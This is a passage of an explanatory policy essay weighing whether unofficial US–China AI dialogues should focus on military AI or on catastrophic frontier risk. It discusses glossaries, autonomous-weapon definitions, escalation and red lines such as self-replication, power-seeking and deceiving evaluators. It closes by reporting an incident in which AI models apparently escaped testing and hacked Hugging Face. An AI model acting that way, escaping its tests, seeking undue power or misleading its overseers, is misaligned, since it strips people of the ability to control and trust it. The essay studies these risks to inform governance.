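# Should unofficial US–China AI dialogues focus on military AI or on catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

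## What are the two kinds of dialogue, and how do they work?

American and Chinese experts outside government have met since 2019 to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), mainly in two forums. One is a bilateral dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began with military AI, which includes any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics to targeting. The other is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which a group of computer scientists started in 2023. They were worried about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and above all about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

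Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are between people who hope to inform policy but do not represent their governments, such as scholars, scientists and former officials. In September, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Washington and Beijing now have Track I talks on AI as well.

Track II has a long history in arms control. In 1957 about thirty scientists from East and West met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to look for ways to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and the conferences that followed won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits them with influence on treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and presents IDAIS as their successor.

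### What unofficial talks can do

Many people in government doubt that these dialogues are worthwhile. Ryan Hass, who helps run the Brookings dialogue, raised that doubt with a fellow participant, the former US official R. David Edelman, in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (July 2026). Edelman's answer had two parts.

The first concerns deniability. People in a Track II meeting explore ideas, not policies, and their governments can disown the results. A professor can suggest a limit on some class of weapon that a serving official could not mention without seeming to offer it. If the idea is badly received, no official has to withdraw it. Edelman compared this with a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, in which he took part for years. The experts wrote down what they could agree on, and governments then took up some of it or dropped it.

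Officials also don't have time to sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write fifty-page studies of every element of a problem, so they rely on outsiders who do.

Edelman did not claim much beyond that, and said that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than a Track I. Its participants cannot commit a government to anything. When Fu and Allen (2020), the first leaders of the Brookings dialogue, publicly described its results in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, they also warned that the shared understandings were those of the experts involved and not necessarily of either government.

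The Chinese participants describe the job in similar terms. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, gives an example in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two presidents agreed in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. Sun would like to extend that principle to other strategic systems, but nobody has settled which systems to include or how to define them, and Sun suggests starting in Track II.

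This is a reasonable defence, though it comes from people with a stake in the practice. But if governments can disown an idea without embarrassment, they can also adopt one without giving credit, which leaves outsiders no good way to tell whether the experts influenced the officials or simply anticipated the same thing. Claims of influence for either forum therefore need discounting. Hass also acknowledges that progress is uneven: some rounds seem to achieve nothing, and then productivity jumps. A bad meeting can also do harm. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the think tank IAPS, covers the harm such events might cause and how to avoid it.

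### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, CISS held a session on AI governance at a security forum in Beijing. Afterwards, Brookings staff proposed a bilateral dialogue to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recounted this at the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped set up the American side, explained the motives there. Talk of an AI arms race was widespread in both capitals, and trust was low. The two sides had almost no channel for discussing the subject, so each might build weapons because it misread what the other was building. The dialogue is bilateral because of the history of nuclear non-proliferation, in which, by Meserole's reading, useful norms first took hold between two powers and then spread.

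Fu led the Chinese side at first, and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank with a long interest in China, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, funded the dialogue. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, has since taken over the American delegation, and Da Wei now directs CISS.

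The original agenda was entirely military. As Allen set it out, it had four questions:

- whether some targets or places should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons;
- how proportionality and human oversight could prevent unintended escalation;
- whether to restrict the data that militaries use to train such weapons, or to forbid attacks that corrupt it;
- what part the two countries should play in building international norms.

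The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, according to CISS, and the second in Munich the following February. The pandemic pushed the next three online. By June 2026 there had been 14 rounds, or about two a year. Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says the teams meet "in neutral countries". That is roughly right, but the first round was in China and several later ones were in Munich, in a country allied to the United States. Kahl's phrase, "third countries", fits better and also covers the rounds in Bali, Venice and Dubai.

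Most of the participants come from the security field. *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) names Li Bin, a professor of international relations, as the leader of the Chinese team in early 2020. The team included the secretary-general of China's arms control association and two engineers from China Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. By 2021 the Chinese project lead was Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. On the American side, a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University moderated a session in Bali in 2024 (CISS, 2024). The participants do not speak for their governments, but some work for institutions that do military research for those governments. This is probably an advantage in a dialogue about weapons, because what they learn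 can easily reach their governments.

The teams deliberately published nothing for the first fourteen months or so. Meserole thinks this took the pressure off, and that dinners and side conversations also helped a surprising amount. The teams exchanged memos before the early rounds, and Meserole most valued the ones in which each side described how it thought AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand how unreliable these systems are, they will expect China to deploy them early and will feel pressure to cut corners on their own testing to keep up. Chinese planners may reason the same way about Americans. A memo showing that the other side knows about the failures gives planners one less reason to rush.

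War games served a related purpose. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, started with short hypotheticals, then moved to full games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Sometimes the Chinese side wrote the scenarios, and the two sides chose to simulate different things, which showed what each feared most.

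This work produced a glossary, reports by each side and some joint writing, including *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*, a Brookings article by members of both delegations.

The Brookings dialogue started as a military one, but its agenda has since moved a long way from Allen's four questions. An executive from Anthropic, the American AI company, spoke at the Bali round. At the next round, in Venice in October 2024, one session covered the risks of advanced AI, including catastrophic ones, according to CISS (2024). In Dubai a year later, the teams worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers and on what "loss of control" means, and they also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, according to CISS (2025). The fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, was mostly about loss of control, alignment (making AI systems pursue what their designers intend) and misuse by non-state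 actors, although CISS (2026) also mentions nuclear and biological security.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. FAR AI, a non-profit research group, organised the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR AI's own account, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

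Sources disagree about when and where the meeting took place. FAR AI's list of events, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, gives the date as 31 October 2023, and Gardels gives the location as Bletchley Park. But CHAI's press release of 31 October, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), says that the scientists met "earlier this month at Ditchley Park near Oxford". So 31 October is the date of the press release, not the meeting. The newsletter AI Safety in China also gives Ditchley as the location. Gardels presumably confused it with Bletchley Park, where the British government's AI Safety Summit opened on 1 November.

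Three more meetings followed:

- Beijing, 10–11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI as partner, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records;
- Venice, 5–8 September 2024, with the Berggruen Institute;
- Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main public event on the subject.

IDAIS seems not to have met in 2026. Many of the same people attended a scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore on 18–19 May of that year, run by different organisers. All four of IDAIS's original conveners sat on the steering committee for the resulting report, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

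The scientists' method is nearly the opposite of the one at Brookings. They talk for a day or more, agree on a statement, sign it by name and publish it in English and Chinese. In Beijing, they also presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. The statements cover red lines, meaning things that AI systems must never do, and how developers could show that their systems will not cross them.

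IDAIS is also international, while the Brookings dialogue is bilateral. The nineteen people who signed the first IDAIS statement, most of them computer scientists, came from the United States, China, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Later signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, a researcher at Anthropic and an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator.

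The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. Two of the people behind the Ditchley meeting, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, founded the forum as a project inside FAR AI. It has since become an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025) and takes no money from AI companies.

Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when writing policy. He was quoted in FAR AI's release on the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. But Zhang is one of the founders, and he didn't name any policy.

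| | Brookings–CISS | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Security scholars, former officials, defence researchers; American and Chinese | Computer scientists, with some governance experts and company staff; several countries |
| Publicity | Private at first, selective reports later | Signed public statements |
| Original agenda | AI in weapons, escalation, human oversight | Catastrophic risk from frontier AI, loss of control |
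| Output | Glossary, reports, war games, personal contacts | Consensus statements, briefings for officials |
| Intended audience | The two governments, chiefly their security officials | Governments everywhere, AI developers, the public |

### One circle of people, and a choice

Some of the same people and institutions have been involved in both forums, which were never rivals. The Berggruen Institute sponsored the Brookings dialogue from the start, its co-founder Gardels wrote in 2020 (*The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*), and in 2024 it hosted IDAIS at its building in Venice. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side of the military talks, signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In February 2026, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference, according to AI Safety in China. Meserole went from Brookings to head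 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and served on the Singapore steering committee with Bengio and Yao.

Experts already cover both subjects to some extent, but even with this overlap, a forum that meets for a day or two, twice a year, can take only a few subjects far enough to be useful. Xiao put the pool of Chinese experts for the Brookings dialogue at nearly 30, and not all of them can come every time. Donors have to decide whose travel to pay for. Officials have little time for long studies, as Edelman said, so they are probably more likely to read one short proposal than five.

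The two subjects also call for different people. A dialogue on military AI needs lawyers, specialists in crisis diplomacy and people who have served in nuclear command to work out, for example, how a false alarm in an AI-assisted warning system might reach a president. Working out how one country could check that another's frontier model will not deceive its testers takes people who train and test such models, some of whom work for companies with secrets to protect. Very few people can do both jobs, so choosing whom to invite to the next round partly means choosing between the two agendas.

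## What is the case for focusing on military AI?

Supporters of the military agenda can point to results. In April 2024, after nine rounds of talks, Brookings listed three understandings that the American and Chinese experts had reached:

- weapons that use AI should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality;
- such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control;
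- humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality protects civilians who are not the target but may be hurt anyway, by making an attack unlawful if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software that recognises a tank can help with distinction. But deciding whether destroying that tank justifies the risk to families in the building behind it means weighing military advantage against harm to civilians, which are very different things, and this is one reason to want a person involved.

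These understandings are modest. The law of war already applied to both countries, so agreeing that it covers AI mostly rules out the argument that the new weapons are a special case. The word "appropriate" lets each side decide how much oversight is enough. The nuclear understanding is the only one that sets a clear line, and it is the one the two presidents endorsed in November 2024.

### The glossary

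The experts also found that they often didn't know what the other side meant. Xiao Qian told the Brookings webinar that they had drawn encouragement from a precedent, the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

The Brookings–CISS teams took the quicker route of comparing definitions rather than negotiating shared ones. Each team collected the definitions its own government's agencies had published, filled the gaps with its own wording, and compared the result with the other side's. They began with six terms, including "autonomy and automation", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings published the American half in August 2024 as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), with a warning that none of its definitions is official. The teams have since added to the list, exchanging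 20 terms for AI risks in February 2025 and each defining nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) says the work produced "consensus on 25 terms", although the teams still disagreed about how to separate autonomy from intelligence. The published definitions differ quite a lot, so the consensus was presumably more about which terms to define than about what they mean.

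The American and Chinese definitions of "meaningful human control", for example, differ. The American entry requires a properly tested weapon and operators who make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target to judge whether the attack is lawful. The Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), notes that this is not an official military term and requires human confirmation at critical points, such as during target verification and just before the strike. An operator who presses "confirm" at each of those points while knowing almost nothing about the target could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

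### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The difference matters more for "autonomous weapon system", the term that any ban would depend on. The American definition, from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

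The Chinese glossary uses a working paper that China submitted to United Nations weapons talks in 2022. China proposed to sort autonomous weapons into an "unacceptable" class, which states should prohibit, and an "acceptable" class, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five traits:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough force to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
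- **Irreversibility:** nobody can stop it after activation.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it carries out its lethal task regardless of conditions and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what humans predicted.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control and people can intervene at any time.

We can try both definitions on the Harpy, an Israeli drone, though neither glossary applies its own to a particular weapon. A crew launches the Harpy towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles until it detects a radar's signals, then dives into the radar and explodes. People choose the area, but nobody approves the individual target.

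The American definition covers the Harpy, but the Chinese ban would not. A Harpy can kill and operates without human help after launch, but it attacks only radars and doesn't learn in flight. It therefore lacks two of the five traits that define the unacceptable class, and falls outside that class even if the crew can't call it back. If they can't, it doesn't meet the conditions for the acceptable class either, so China's scheme can leave an existing weapon in neither class.

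Suppose the two governments signed a ban on "autonomous weapons" without noticing that they define the term differently. If China kept drones like the Harpy in service, American officials would consider it a violation, but Chinese officials would not. Discovering this disagreement in a seminar would do much less harm than discovering it after signing a treaty.

The comparison also shows how little China has offered to give up, since hardly any commander would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, complained in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022) that China supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons while Chinese companies exported weapons that they advertised as lethal and autonomous. Under the five-trait definition there may be no contradiction, which makes the definition very convenient for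 China. The Chinese military's official 2011 dictionary, quoted in Kania (2020), has a broader term, "AI weapon", which it defines as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, with no requirement that it be unstoppable or indiscriminate.

The American text is not stable either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The paper argues for a wider definition that would include software that picks targets and directs other weapons. American officials don't always describe the current rule accurately. One told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of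 human judgment over the use of force", and its definition describes weapons that need no operator after activation. So the glossary will need regular updates, which a standing dialogue can provide.

### Militaries use these systems now

Military AI is already in use, which is a reason to focus on it that doesn't depend on any forecast. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, by CSIS's count, and software that recognises targets or helps a drone navigate is routine. Most of these drones still depend on human operators, and nobody has fielded one that is autonomous from start to finish, although Russia has come closest with its V2U drone.

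The United States is moving in the same direction. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then asked for about $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the next step, a command dedicated to autonomous warfare.

The clearest American case of AI in targeting comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Careful checking becomes difficult at that pace, though people may have had longer than that to consider each target, because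 many teams work in parallel and planners had presumably picked some of the targets before the war.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

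Minab is therefore good evidence that AI has a part in decisions about whom to attack, but much weaker evidence that AI caused this error. None of these accounts describes a weapon that chose the school by itself. If people approved the target, neither country's definition of an autonomous weapon covers what happened, and a dialogue limited to autonomous weapons would leave it out. The understanding on human oversight does apply, which is a reason to discuss what "appropriate" means when software proposes targets faster than staff can check them. American officers would presumably use Maven in a crisis with China too, because in March 2026 the Pentagon made it a permanent programme and, in effect, the backbone of its command network.

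Governments also control these decisions directly. A defence ministry can change how its own forces use AI by issuing an order, without persuading a company or passing a law. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. This strongly suggests that the Pentagon expects to make such decisions itself. The Brookings–CISS teams have a way to reach the officials who decide, since the teams invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments, according to Xiao and Zhu.

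### How a mistake could become a war

An AI system doesn't have to be very capable to contribute to a nuclear catastrophe. In Gregory Allen's example, a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI wrongly reports that American forces are launching a surprise attack. China strikes in what its leaders believe is self-defence, and a war begins. The cause is misclassified sensor data, a kind of error machine-learning systems have always made, rather than an AI pursuing its own goals or deceiving people.

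Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, describes such dangers more fully in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, and sorts them by level. At the tactical level, AI helps individual units process intelligence and shortens the time between seeing a target and firing at it. Qi thinks the effects of a failure at this level are relatively limited, although they can spread.

At the operational level, which covers a whole theatre of war, software merges information from several services and recommends where to send forces and direct fire. Suppose an unmanned American boat fires on a Chinese patrol ship by mistake. Chinese software flags the shot and recommends dispersing aircraft and ships. American software classifies the dispersal as preparation for an attack and recommends dispersing American aircraft and ships too. Each recommendation is sensible, but each leaves the other side's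 officers less time to ask whether the original shot was an accident. Qi worries that a battle at this speed could move too fast for human commanders, or "seduce" them into following it. Jacquelyn Schneider's war games for the dialogue rehearsed accidents like this.

At the strategic level, AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering one. To protect this capability, countries hide some of their weapons, for instance on submarines or mobile launchers. If AI made it possible to find those weapons, the stronger side might be tempted to destroy them in a first strike. The weaker side, fearing this, might decide in a crisis to fire its missiles before losing them. Qi calls this the "use it or lose it" dilemma.

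Unlike the others, this danger doesn't depend on the technology failing. It grows as the AI gets better, and testing for reliability doesn't reduce it. Qi doesn't show that either country can find the other's hidden weapons today, and says the dilemma could arise "in theory". But the danger exists even if a government only fears that its rival can find them. Qi proposes a commitment not to use nuclear weapons first, which China has long favoured and the United States has not accepted, so agreeing on the danger wouldn't lead the two countries to agree on what to do.

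Qi also warns that misjudgement would become much more likely if leaders in a crisis relied too heavily on AI advice that was based on flawed data or that an enemy had manipulated with deepfakes or cyberattacks.

The two governments' published policies leave some room for modest rules on military AI. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary that the Pentagon's procedures are meant to ensure that such weapons operate within geographical limits, allow termination and resist tampering (Gallego 2026). China's *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* calls on all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent in developing and using military AI. Qi fairly describes the two approaches as compatible "in spirit", but the documents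 differ in kind. The directive binds the American armed forces, though a president can have it rewritten, and Gallego wrote his letter because he feared that a hurried rewrite would weaken it. China's paper sets out how all states should behave, and outsiders can learn little from it about what Chinese officers must do before they field a weapon.

Still, rules that require neither side to give up a weapon seem possible. For example, the two sides could agree to notify each other of accidents, or set up a channel like the one Qi proposes to quickly determine whether an AI-related anomaly is real.

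### Why progress may be slow

The obvious difficulty is that China's military uses of AI are "still shrouded in secrecy", as Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission. Rivalry adds to the difficulty. In an ordinary security dilemma, each side arms only to protect what it has, and reassurance can help. Qi thinks the competition in military AI is worse, because both countries hope to use the technology to change the balance in their own favour.

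Cybersecurity is a discouraging precedent for talks on military AI. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who takes part in the military AI dialogue, told the Brookings webinar that governments had spent a lot of time on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace. They lacked the technology to verify who was complying, so they ended up accusing each other of violations. Lu thought talks about AI safety had started better because they were more technical and nobody wants AI to get out of control. This is a point in favour of focusing on catastrophic risk instead.

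Supporters of a military focus reply that experts can do a good deal without secrets. They wrote the glossaries largely from published documents, and the war games used invented accidents. Chinese specialists also discuss the dangers openly. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of their writings, found that many worried about untrustworthy AI in military use, including the risk of escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on their own side. This reply works well for discussion but poorly for limits on weapons, because an inspector who looks at a drone from the outside can't tell what its software will do after an update.

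A complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control would be the simplest rule, but Sun Chenghao considers it unrealistic and thinks the two sides should also consider AI's possible benefits. Better software might, for instance, filter out some false alarms. The existing principle is much narrower than a ban. It requires only that humans decide on launch, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system would still comply with it. Qi points out that AI enters at many places in a large system of people and machines, so the issue is not simply who controls "the button".

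Sun proposes breaking nuclear systems and possible conflicts down into steps, assessing the risk at each one, and looking for red lines that both sides can accept. For example, a satellite detects heat, software classifies it as a missile, officers assess the warning, advisers present options, a leader decides, and a network carries the order. AI could be used at any of these steps. The two sides might agree that a separate sensor must confirm any warning from an AI system before it reaches a leader. Neither could easily verify that the other was complying, but each has a strong reason to follow such a rule, because acting on a false alarm would endanger its own country as much as the one it attacked.

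It is unclear whether China's military will take part. When Gregory Allen worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Department twice asked to discuss AI risk with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and both times the PLA refused to put it on the agenda. Chinese diplomats still publicly called for dialogue. Allen explains that the PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the government, so the foreign ministry can't easily speak for it.

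Since 2022, Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the state, has personally endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, which carries more weight with the PLA than a foreign ministry statement. The two governments also held AI talks in 2024, and their presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume them. But neither step amounts to talks between the two militaries. In June 2026 Qi was still proposing a regular channel on military AI as something the countries "could explore", which suggests that they didn't have one.

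Xiao and Zhu predicted in 2024 that general AI governance would be easier to take up in official talks than military AI, and concluded that unofficial military talks "remain necessary". If officers won't discuss a subject, scholars can at least keep discussing it, and some of the Chinese scholars come from a military university. But the same reluctance makes it less likely that anyone in the PLA will act on what the scholars produce.

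Sun's own advice on military matters is that the two countries should promote and deepen the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". They could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and reaffirm it together at the United Nations. This advice suits Beijing, since a principle without details reveals nothing about Chinese forces. But Sun is a fellow at the centre that runs the Chinese side of the dialogue, so the American team should probably treat the advice as a realistic guide to what its counterparts can deliver. Sun sees "considerable room" for cooperation outside the military field, where the risks Sun lists include the loss of control over advanced AI.

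## What is the case for focusing on frontier catastrophic risk?

The scientists who met at Ditchley in October 2023 asked governments for much more than the Brookings experts have. In their statement, which CHAI published in full, they warned that terrorists might soon use AI to help build weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. They wanted governments to coordinate with each other and, at home, to register every model above some level of capability, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make frontier developers submit to independent audits.

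Their most drastic proposal was for red lines. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. The scientists didn't say where any of the lines should be.

### From Beijing to London

They did so five months later in Beijing. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which rules out building new systems as capable as itself;
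- act to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The rule on copying protects people's ability to shut a system down. A company can stop a program by switching off the machines it runs on, but not if the program has copied itself to computers the company doesn't know about. The rule on self-improvement is weaker than it looks, because it allows any improvement that people approve and help with. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel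 Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. A company that approved automated research and kept a few staff involved would arguably comply with the rule, even if the staff could no longer follow what the models were doing.

The rule on power-seeking is the vaguest. An agent that gives itself an administrator's password to finish a task has increased its power, but people will disagree about whether it did so "unduly". The rule on deception matters most for enforcement, because tests for the other four are worthless if a model can hide its abilities.

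The scientists turned to enforcement in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals, the first of which is that national safety authorities prepare for emergencies together. An international body would get them to adopt registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger a pre-agreed response).

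The second proposal would require a developer to make a safety case before deploying any model above a set level of capability. A safety case is a quantitative argument that a system is safe, strong enough to convince the scientific community. This would put the burden of proof on the developer instead of the regulator. The third was for research on verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement. Possible methods include outside audits, software that logs how developers train their models, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

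At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists said that some existing systems had already shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This was a stronger claim than any in the Beijing text, because a propensity is something a model tends to do, not just something it can do. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the signatories wanted mandatory safety evaluations, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines". "Verifiable" is the important addition, since the Beijing list had left open how one country could check another.

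IDAIS met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, and the resulting statement is the most urgent of the five. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They mentioned loss of control, their original worry, only near the end, as one of the later dangers that cyberattacks should warn us about. The scientists had moved towards the part of their agenda that governments find easiest to accept.

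### What would count as crossing a line?

The Beijing rule on cyberattacks looks like one of the easier ones to test. It covers any system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Since the rule is about ability, testers don't have to wait for a real attack. They could build a replica of a company's network, tell a model to break in, and record how far it gets.

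They would first have to decide what "autonomously" means, including whether it covers a case where a criminal picks the target and the model does everything else. One possible rule is that a model acts autonomously if nobody helps it after the first instruction.

"Serious" is harder, because the statement gives no figure. Even if regulators set a threshold of $10 million, the replica isn't a real business, so the testers would have to estimate what the same break-in would cost a real one. That would depend on the victim. A day without computers might cost a small shop a few thousand dollars, but at a hospital, patients might die.

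The threshold for the success rate has to take into account how easily an attacker can try again. If the model succeeds in 3 percent of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The testers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. They should probably switch them off for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, because an attacker can switch them off too.

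The developer is best placed to run these tests, but it also wants to pass them. In Venice the scientists therefore proposed outside auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. They also proposed "early-warning thresholds" below each red line, and crossing one would trigger stricter checks. In London they added that governments and developers should jointly set the cyber thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and that leading countries should each be able to run their own evaluations.

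None of this settles how Washington would know that a Chinese model had passed, or how Beijing would know that an American one had. An American auditor who ran hacking tests on an unreleased Chinese model would learn what American intelligence agencies would like to know. The rule's wording, "no AI system," also makes no exception for armed forces, so a cyberweapon that either military built with AI could breach it. Neither government seems likely to accept that, so the frontier agenda can't avoid military AI entirely.

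### Why the two countries might cooperate

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". Neither government gains anything if a terrorist releases a pathogen, and neither can prevent it alone. If American models refuse to help design one but an equally capable Chinese open-weight model doesn't, the terrorist will use the Chinese model. Safeguards in one country therefore protect people less as the other catches up. According to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in benchmark scores between the top Chinese models and their American rivals at about 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

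The same reasoning applies outside the models, to companies that synthesise genetic material. Someone who wants to make a virus from a computer design may have to order from one of them. In London, the scientists asked governments to coordinate on mandatory screening of these orders, since a buyer rejected by companies in one country can try those in another.

The argument is less straightforward for loss of control, because a developer already has good reasons to keep control of its own systems and the United States doesn't need China's help to test American models. But neither country can protect itself from a system that the other loses control of, and each may cut corners on safety if it expects the other to.

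Unofficial talks are also well suited to frontier risk because they can include the outside experts governments rely on. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety researchers know most about frontier risks, while governments have the power to act. Officials own the military systems under discussion, but they often have to ask outsiders what frontier systems can do. IDAIS has only partly filled this gap. Staff of Anthropic and of the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun have signed its statements, but nobody working at OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears on the signatory lists from the first four meetings.

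### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's absence seems more important since July 2026. On 21 July, the company announced that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face the week before. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts a vast public collection of AI models and data. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Xiao writes that the agent reportedly escaped during testing.

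Hugging Face had already found the intruder. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the agent seemed to have acted without any human starting or directing the attack. But Hugging Face also said it thought it had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved, so it apparently still suspected that humans had started it.

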